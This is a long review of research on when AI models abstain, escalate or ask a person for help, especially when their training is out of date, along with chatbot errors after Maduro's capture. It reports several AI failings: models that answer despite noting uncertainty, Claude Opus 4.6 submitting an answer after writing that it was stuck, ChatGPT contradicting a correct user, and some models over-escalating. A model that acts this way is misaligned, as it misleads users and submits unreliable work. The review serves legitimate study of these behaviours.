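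A separate threshold is more practical when conditions change, because an operator who learns that a law has changed can raise it the same day without retraining the model. But the confidence score still has to be lower for the affected questions. A model that learned the old lead limit from decades of documents would give the same figure every time, so checking whether its answers vary would not reveal the error. A probe trained on answers that were right before the change would probably miss the error too.

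### Questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods. In one example, the question was who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the correct response was that there was no answer.

The experiment used TimeQA, a question set in which each question comes with a passage of text. The model earned 1 point for saying "No Answer" when the passage didn't determine an answer. When there was an answer, it earned up to 2 points, depending on how closely its response matched the correct text. A wrong answer or a needless "No Answer" earned 0. Using the correct format earned a further half point.

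On an answerable question, then, a wrong guess scored no lower than abstaining. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the passage contains no answer and, if it does contain one, a 50% chance that the model finds it. Abstaining earns 0.4 points on average. Answering earns 0.6 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.6 points, even though the answer would be wrong 70% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with this reward. This model correctly identified 20% more of the unanswerable questions than a version with fine-tuning alone. It also outperformed GPT-4o on exactly correct answers, by 3.46% on the easier questions and 5.80% on the harder ones. But fine-tuning made models overconfident, and reinforcement learning carried similar risks. The researchers also found a trade-off between overall accuracy and abstention, and had difficulty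 choosing the reward and the share of unanswerable questions for training.

This experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognize that its training is out of date, because whether a question was answerable depended on the passage the model was given. If a passage from 2020 gives a lead limit of 70, a question about the limit is answerable, so this training wouldn't teach a model to abstain even if the limit has since changed.

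### How models decide whether to answer

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models answer questions that have no answer. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference meant that the model favoured answering, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

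One study tested ten open models on questions that nobody can answer, passages without the requested information, and questions with a necessary document removed. The models usually favoured answering less when a question was unanswerable than when it was answerable, so they had some information about which questions were answerable. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

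A language model consists of many layers, and each component in a layer adds its output to a running total. To find the components behind the decision, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise the difference on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates towards open or closed. Components promoted answering if their gates stayed open despite the push to close, and abstention if their gates stayed closed despite the push to open.

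In the median model, these components made up about 5% of the total. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input reduced needless abstentions to 13%, and its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own. On two sets of questions it had not been trained on, the average improvement was 6.9 points.

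This is evidence that some models have the information they need to abstain but don't use it. But Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. A question about the lead limit has an answer, and an outdated model has learned the wrong one, so there may be no internal signal of doubt for a classifier to detect.

### Does abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

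AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and three co-authors released in 2025, tests whether models abstain from answering, using 20 sets of questions. Some questions lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have several possible meanings. Others are matters of opinion or have unknown answers. The set most relevant to outdated training contains questions whose answers have changed since the models were trained.

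Mohamadi and colleagues cite the benchmark's results as part of the evidence that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers makes models worse at abstaining. Such models may keep answering even when they write in their reasoning that they are unsure. Nguyen and colleagues report that larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably solve the problem.

Arora and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test whether caution learned on maths problems carries over to other subjects. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and has a maximum of 1. Their model's average score rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a similar model with general training, scored 0.590.

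The caution carried over, but the score is less impressive than it seems. Of the 8,220 questions, 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have an F1 score of about 0.62 on all the questions combined. That is better than Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average and not far below the cautious model's, though the comparison is rough because the researchers averaged the scores of the 20 sets. The benchmark also counts declining an answerable question as a mistake, even when the question is too hard for the model and asking for help would be sensible.

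The effect of the cautious instruction also varied between the 20 sets. Only one set covers answers that have changed, so the average is weak evidence about outdated training.

Reinforced Hesitation also carried over from one set of medical questions to another. But in all these tests, the trainers could have included similar questions in training, which they can't do for a change that hasn't happened yet.

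### Training on events after the cutoff

Before rewarding a model for abstaining, a trainer has to know whether its answer would have been wrong. Trainers cannot know this for changes that will happen after training, so they have to train on substitute cases and hope that the behaviour carries over to the real ones.

One substitute is to train a model on events that happened after its knowledge ends. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this for forecasting in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions about events between January 2024 and April 2025. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these questions and tested it on events from May to August 2025. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model could read only news articles published at least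 a month before the event.

The model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right. Part of its reward was

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the true chance of being right is p, this reward averages 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance. An honest report averages p², which gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions, since raising p from 0 to 0.10 adds only 0.01. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, so they added a reward for accuracy.

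On the later events, the model was about as accurate and as well calibrated as much larger commercial models. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is direct evidence that training a model on events after its cutoff can improve its calibration on even later events.

This is still some way from the ability to notice outdated training. The model was rewarded for accurate probabilities and never had to decide whether to abstain, although an operator could add a threshold for abstaining. The test covered only the four months after the training questions ended. Qwen3's developers do not state a training cutoff, so the model may already have known the outcomes of some early training questions. Most importantly, a forecasting question is obviously about the future.

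Training a model to forecast can also make it answer more often. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper, showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models' confidence less accurate and that a similar reward for honest probabilities improved it. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,100 forecasting questions gave a Qwen3.5 model a lower calibration error than any of the leading models in the comparison. The trained model also submitted forecasts more often than before, and did so almost every time. It made 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8, and relied more on the evidence it already had. Answering this readily suits a forecaster, who has to give some probability, but a model that has to hand over cases it can't judge needs to learn not to answer them.

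Another substitute is to have a model pretend that its knowledge ended earlier. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026), a critic receives an answer and a cutoff date and judges whether the answer relies on later information. An answer may state that an event was planned before the cutoff, but not that it took place afterwards. Trainers can train models on these critiques, and they know all the correct judgements because the events have already happened.

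However, pretending not to know something is different from not knowing it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. The models scored about 0.24 on the later questions but 0.11 on the earlier ones, even though they were told to ignore what they knew about the outcomes. Training a model with a pretended cutoff might therefore teach it to hide knowledge it has rather than to notice when it has none.

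Trainers can also use fictional future events. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) made up elections, disasters and sporting events for 2030 to 2035. They trained three small models on facts about these events, and 40% of the training pairs about the events marked abstaining as better than making up an answer. The researchers then asked 258 questions that the models had no way of answering, including some about other events in those years or later. The table shows how often the models correctly abstained.

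| Model | Before training | After training on invented events | After adding general training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

Two of the three models abstained less often after training on the invented events, despite the examples of abstention. Learning some facts about the 2030s may have made them more willing to answer other questions about the period. Adding general training data reversed the drop in abstention for Llama but only partly for OLMo.

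The experiment also showed that abstention can keep models from using new information. When the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and used methods that looked up the new facts in a database, the models abstained on 73% of answerable questions and got only 17% right. The search often missed the relevant fact, but models also abstained when it was found. Putting the facts directly in the prompt worked much better, and Llama got 63% right.

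None of these experiments rewarded a model for abstaining on familiar facts that had changed since its training, and then tested it on facts that changed later. Such training could teach a model which kinds of fact change often, but a model given only the date would still have to treat all facts of one kind alike. With λ at 9 and the earlier figures for legal limits, it should answer every question about those limits one year after its training data end, when its chance of being right is 91%, and decline every one after two years, when the chance is 88%. Declining would avoid outdated answers but also withhold correct answers about the limits that had not changed.

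## Experiments with agents that can ask a person

Unlike a model that only abstains, an agent that asks for help gets an answer and continues the task. Researchers can therefore measure whether asking improved the result and how many of the requests were worth making. In most of these experiments, a program answers in place of a person. This keeps the tests cheap and repeatable, but it means that help always comes immediately from a helper that knows the answer.

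### A coin that moved

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. The coin was always at the far right in the training levels but could be anywhere in the test levels.

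An agent trained on the first kind of level learned to run to the right-hand end, which had always earned the reward. In the test it ran and jumped as well as before but ignored the coin, sometimes leaping over it. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the scheduler that kept booking restaurants during a pandemic failed in the same way. A developer who can train on levels where the coin and the right-hand wall are apart may be able to prevent it, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a method. Trinh and colleagues studied what an agent can do when its training included no such levels.

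The researchers trained a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins and used it as a mentor. The first agent could ask for help at any step, and the mentor then chose the move for that step. The researchers did not penalize the agent for asking. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when it asked equally often under each method.

Five of the signals for asking came from the probabilities the agent gave its possible moves. With one, the agent asked whenever the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold. The others used the probability of the move it had picked, the raw scores behind these probabilities, or how evenly the probabilities were spread. Two more signals came from Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that fits a tight sphere around familiar examples and measures how far a new one lies from the centre. One used the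 image of the game, and the other used the agent's internal representation, the numbers its network computes from the image before choosing a move.

The agent reached the coin more often with any of these signals than without help. The five signals based on move probabilities did about equally well. The image detector did barely better than those five, and the internal-representation detector did better than the image detector. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five probability signals and roughly matched the detectors.

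Trinh and colleagues examined the runs to find out why. With the probability signals, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when the coin came into view. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

The rate of requests also suggests that the agent did not find the new levels strange. The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's confidence in the training levels, and a threshold that its confidence fell below on 20% of training steps also produced requests on about 20% of test steps. If the new levels had seemed strange to the agent, that share should have risen. Moving the coin changed the right thing to do but left the agent's overall confidence about the same.

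The researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels, only to measure how much better an agent could do. At each step, the controller chose between the agent's move and the mentor's. One controller received the game image and the other only the agent's internal representation. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone.

The controller with the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with the internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). It asked mainly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the reward by running right, without representing the coin. A controller that uses only the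 agent's internal representation cannot respond to something missing from that representation.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because it comes from how one controller behaved and not from a search for the coin in the network's activity. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for confidence-based alarms in general. Unlike in the question about the Irish lead limit, the change was plainly visible in the input, and the agent missed it because training had taught it to ignore things that made no difference then.

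*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 19 environments: eleven video games, three grid puzzles and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The agents mastered one set of tasks and then faced different ones, with a trained or programmed expert available. This time the researchers penalized asking. For each step on which the expert took control, they deducted a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so an agent that always asked kept a fraction 1 − α of the expert's score. They scored each method over a range of values of α.

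Before the agent faces new tasks, a developer has to choose a rule for when it should ask for help. Danesh and colleagues proposed testing candidate rules on the training tasks, with an undertrained version of the agent standing in for the struggling agent and the fully trained agent acting as the expert. The developer keeps whichever rule does best. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the researchers decided how weak to make the undertrained version partly from the real agent's score on the new tasks, which a developer would not have when choosing a rule. They also left out environments in which they could not build a realistic enough stand-in.

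No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, was again among the strongest. In ten environments the signals based on move scores clearly beat Deep SVDD, whereas Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun. A signal's success in one changed environment is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

### Tasks with details removed

These agents were small networks trained for one game or task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models on 300 tasks. Half required changes to real software, and half required a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. All the tasks came from existing benchmarks that give complete instructions.

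Annotators then inserted three to five "blockers" into each task. A blocker is a gap that an agent must fill to complete the task correctly and can fill only by asking. About 42% were missing details, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database. About 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one for countries in the Middle East, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about northern California that named schools in southern California.

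Agents could ask questions of a simulated colleague run by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which compared each question with the list of blockers. If the question targeted a blocker, the agent received the stored answer. Otherwise it received "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model usually solved when given every detail. Lucky guesses and lack of skill therefore explain little of the results.

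Most blockers were not visible at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. To catch these, an agent has to start work, notice that something is missing, and stop to ask.

The researchers scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

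recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Low recall means the agent missed gaps, and low precision means it wasted the colleague's time. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80/0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that finds the gaps by asking about everything therefore gets a low Ask-F1, whereas an ordinary average of recall and precision would be 44% in this example.

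The table gives the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
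| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Every model solved far fewer tasks when it had to decide for itself when to ask. The experiment's design causes part of the drop, because an agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual 39.3%. One overlooked assumption can ruin real work in the same way, but the number of solved tasks understates how many gaps the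 better models noticed.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked one to two questions per database task, although the tasks had about four blockers each. They mostly acted on wrong assumptions without detecting that information was missing. GPT-5.4 based one query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the accompanying notes stated that the column did not exist. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get a useful answer.

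Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 failures with the help of another language model. Among the database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, they found this pattern in 9 of 20 cases (45%) when the model had no one to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it could ask. The sample is small, but it suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

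### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. An agent's Ask-F1 is known only at the end of a task, so they broke it into smaller rewards. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found.

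Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. *HiL-Bench*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that the model solved more tasks. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though these gains were smaller.

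The rewards imply a price for asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds a quarter of a point at the end. If a question has a probability q of hitting a new blocker, asking it earns on average

0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) + 0.25q = 0.65q − 0.1,

which is positive when q is above about 0.15. A model can therefore gain by asking a question that is likely to be irrelevant five times out of six. That may suit a patient colleague with a quick answer, but an operator whose staff are expensive would need a larger deduction.

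A bigger difficulty is that every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers. The researchers never trained or tested the model on a complete task, where the right number of questions is zero. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve alone, but it may instead have learned to assume that instructions always leave things out. This habit would carry over from databases to software just as well, because the software tasks had blockers too. Where breaks are rare, it would produce mostly needless requests. A mixture of complete and incomplete tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

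### Newer models and firmer instructions

Newer models do much better. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Scale Labs doesn't label these scores, and they aren't directly comparable with the results of the original study, in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks. The study's finding that no leading model had closed most of the gap described the models of early 2026. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar ones.

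The software and instructions around a model also affect how often it asks questions and how many tasks it solves. Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran the tasks in commercial coding tools for *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026). With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of the tasks. The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and firm instructions saying that Codex would fail unless it asked. With these changes, Codex solved 53% of the tasks, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7.

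The best changes the researchers found for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, raised its result only from 3% to 15%. Telling it that it must ask had little effect, but forbidding it to infer missing details from the existing code had more. Existing code is the wrong source when the requirements have changed, because an agent that fills gaps from it will tend to repeat what people did before. The same request to "ask more" can therefore greatly change one system's behavior and barely affect another's, so an operator has to test the whole system to learn what the request does.

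### Acting on stated odds

The agents in HiL-Bench had to notice that something was missing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that difficulty by telling the model how likely its prediction was to be right, then tested whether it chose sensibly between acting and escalating.

The study used four kinds of recorded human decision: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each prompt described one case and gave a statistic about similar ones, such as that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case, though nobody answered the cases it escalated.

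All eight models escalated less often when the stated accuracy was higher, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its figure.

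Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a question, and a threshold of 91% makes sense if it costs about eleven times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would therefore change how many mistakes it accepts to save staff time, probably without knowing it.

The researchers also left the statistic out to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they inferred that its estimate was 90%. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications and 27 too high for some comments. The inference assumes that leaving out the statistic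 changes only a model's estimate of its accuracy. The method would underestimate the confidence of a model that escalates simply because it has less information.

Next, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model correctly chose to act or escalate, given the stated accuracy.

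| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, the costs helped only when the model could also reason at length before choosing. Reasoning alone made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

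Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that subtracted the stated accuracy from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied this by the cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered hotels, loans and comments, with mistakes costing between 2 and 50 times as much as escalating. The model then made the right choice in essentially every test, including 100% of the film cases, although none of its training examples were about films.

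That 100% measures how well the model applied the rule to the number it was given. Without that number, the model followed the same steps using an accuracy it invented, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice only about 84% of the time. The invented figure rarely mattered when a mistake cost two or fifty times as much as escalating, because the thresholds of 50% and 98% are well outside that range. When a mistake cost four times as much, the threshold was 75%, and the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

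A structural break has a similar effect, except that the prompt still includes the statistic. Suppose a lender has approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and the threshold is again 75%, so the model should act. If the lender then tightens its rules and approves only 60% of these applicants, the model should escalate. But the statistic in the prompt stays at 91% until someone recalculates it from new decisions. Until then, the fine-tuned model would do the arithmetic correctly and still act on every such application.

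DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not test how the model treats a statistic that is wrong or old. In their training, the stated accuracy was always the right input, so the model had no examples that would teach it to question one. A model could in principle learn to ask how old a statistic is, but its training examples would need to include dates and some outdated figures.

### Outdated information in a patient's file

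*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included outdated information, but in the case file rather than in the model's training. The researchers wrote 40 medical office scenarios and made 400 test episodes from them. In each episode, the model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person. For example, it was supposed to answer a routine request to refill a prescription. If the dose was missing, it was supposed to ask, and if the patient then mentioned signs of an overactive thyroid, it was supposed to escalate.

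The researchers tested five small open models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, and told them that missing a needed escalation was worse than making an unnecessary one. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 91% of episodes with complete information, but failed to escalate in 97% and 46%, respectively, of the episodes that required it.

In one set of episodes, an outdated summary followed the newer information and repeated the old facts. This hardly affected the two models, which chose correctly 91% and 94% of the time. When two sources contradicted each other, those figures were 0% and 12%. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 94% of the time with the outdated summary and 78% with contradictory sources. So these models could often ignore an old fact when they were also given the new one. That is easier than coping with outdated training, where the model may have only the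 old fact.

Escalating on low stated confidence alone brought no improvement. Stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95%, depending on the model, and was hardly lower when the model was wrong. Zheng and colleagues did better with a simple program that searched the text for signs of danger, contradiction or missing information. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not require escalation.

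But the program depended on exact wording. It recognised every phrase in a set of 30 trigger phrases but none of their paraphrases. It also mistook "pharmacy, lot number" for a report of a numb arm, because those words contain the letters "arm" and "numb". Hand-written alarms like these can catch only problems that someone anticipated, described in roughly the words that person expected. The scores also depend on one author's judgement of the right action in each episode, and no clinician reviewed those judgements.

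### A changed world and a person who answers

The language-model experiments test whether a model asks when a task has a gap, or whether it acts sensibly on odds it has been given. After a silent change, the task looks complete and the odds look sound, so a model could do well in HiL-Bench and apply the cost rule perfectly, and still give the old lead limit without asking anyone.

The CoinRun experiment and its successor do change the environment after training, but only in games and simulations. Their helpers are also unusually good. The CoinRun mentor had trained on the levels that confused the agent. The theorems about mentors similarly assume that the mentor is reliable.

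In other experiments, agents face unfamiliar conditions without a person to ask. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests language-model agents in environments whose hidden rules change, and finds that they remain poor at recognising the change and revising their beliefs. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed something that an agent's successful strategy relied on, such as a tool's location, while keeping the task solvable. Agents did much worse, but training on such changes helped them adapt to new ones. Agents in both studies had to adapt on their own. In *When to ASK* (2026), game-playing agents get help in unfamiliar states from a language model, whose own training may be out of date.

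*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) comes closer to the problem of out-of-date training. It studied a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The team recorded 160 attempts in familiar arrangements and 469 with objects in new places or objects the robot had never seen. An expert marked each step at which the planned movement did not advance the task. The team then trained a small classifier to predict these marks from how uncertain the model was about each part of the movement.

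In one comparison, this classifier requested help on 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% of steps in successful ones. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded made fewer needless requests, asking on 0.8% of steps in successful attempts, but it asked on only 10.5% of steps in failed ones. The classifier therefore detected more trouble when trained on detailed labels, but labelling took an expert's time and involved some subjective judgements. The experiment measured when the robot should have asked for help, but no one stepped in to help it.

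*ARMADA* (2025) tests a real change in conditions with real human operators. Several robots worked at once in scenes that were new to them, while software monitored them for failures and brought in the operators to share control. The researchers trained the robots further after each 20-minute round, and the robots' success rate rose over three rounds. The method relies on tasks visibly going wrong, so it would miss a change that had no visible effect on the task.

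The researchers also wanted operators to be busy, because each intervention supplied new training data. Several robots produced more than twice as many interventions as one robot in the same time, which the researchers counted as an advantage. This could be a drawback for a system meant to ask only when it has to.

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What changed after training | Who helped | How the researchers treated needless requests |
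|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin's position | Another trained agent | Compared methods at equal rates of asking |
| Danesh and colleagues | Levels and tasks | Trained or programmed experts | Deducted points for each step with the expert |
| HiL-Bench | Nothing; details were missing | A language model with stored answers | Counted irrelevant questions, but only in tasks with gaps |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Nothing; the prompt gave the odds | Nobody | Compared each choice with the cost rule |
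| Healthcare episodes | Nothing; information changed within an episode | Nobody | Gave them a fifth of the cost of a missed escalation |
| *INSIGHT* | Objects and their positions | Nobody | Counted requests during successful attempts |
| *ARMADA* | The scene | Human operators | Valued interventions as training data |

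## Deployed systems in events they were not trained for

In most of the experiments, researchers chose what would change, and in many they also supplied a helper who was always available. Deployed systems face unplanned changes, with only the help their operators have arranged. Such cases usually become public because something visibly went wrong, so they can show how a system fails to ask for help, or asks too much, but not how often either happens.

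### Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the United States had neither invaded Venezuela nor captured Maduro. According to *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, ChatGPT attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise of the question. Claude denied the events at first, but then searched the web and gave a correct account. Google's chatbot also answered correctly.

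News organisations had already reported the capture, so a search could have found it, and the question also mentioned it. ChatGPT and Perplexity contradicted a user who had more information about it than they did.

WIRED described such errors as expected behaviour, because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On January 5, it gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. Because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search and called the failure a product defect.

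The repeat shows that a model with old training data could answer the question, but it doesn't show why the first attempt failed. By January 5 there was far more coverage. OpenAI may also have intervened, since Marcus tried similar questions a couple of hours after reading about the failure and thought the company had already fixed it. Perplexity explained to WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. That explanation supports the Tow Center's view that the fault can lie in how a system handles a question.

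The two explanations are compatible. ChatGPT's old training data still had Maduro in power, and because ChatGPT did not search for newer information, it presented this to the user as fact. A developer can fix the search decision without waiting for a new model.

Chatbots do not search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. As CJR describes it, an automated system decides from the prompt and its context whether a search is worthwhile, and the companies do not disclose how. This is the same kind of decision as whether to ask a person, but with a much cheaper helper. At the prices used earlier, a search costs $1 and is right 97% of the time, while a mistake costs $200. The chatbot should then search whenever its own chance of being right is below

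1 − 0.03 − 1/200 = 96.5%.

The difficulty is again in estimating that chance. A model trained on years of text about President Maduro may be more than 96.5% confident that he is in office.

Searching does not help if the model then dismisses what it finds. For *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on January 5, a reporter for the Indian outlet Republic World asked four chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. The article says Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculation, and later told the reporter that Trump was not the sitting president. The article attributes ChatGPT's errors to the training cutoff of GPT-5.2, which it gives as August 31, 2025. But Trump had taken office seven months before that date, so the cutoff cannot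 explain the mistake about his presidency if the reporter was using GPT-5.2. This is one reporter's informal test, and the Tow Center got a correct answer at about the same time.

These errors can also occur months after an event. On January 6, in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. The chatbot insisted on a false claim about the award, which was three months old.

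### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of six commercial chatbots, which gives a better idea of how common such errors were. Each day for two weeks, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked the chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, and two others scored above 93%. Across all six, 1,497 of 12,600 answers (about 12%) were wrong. The chatbots therefore did not typically deny the day's biggest story outright. In a parallel test without answer options, however, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower.

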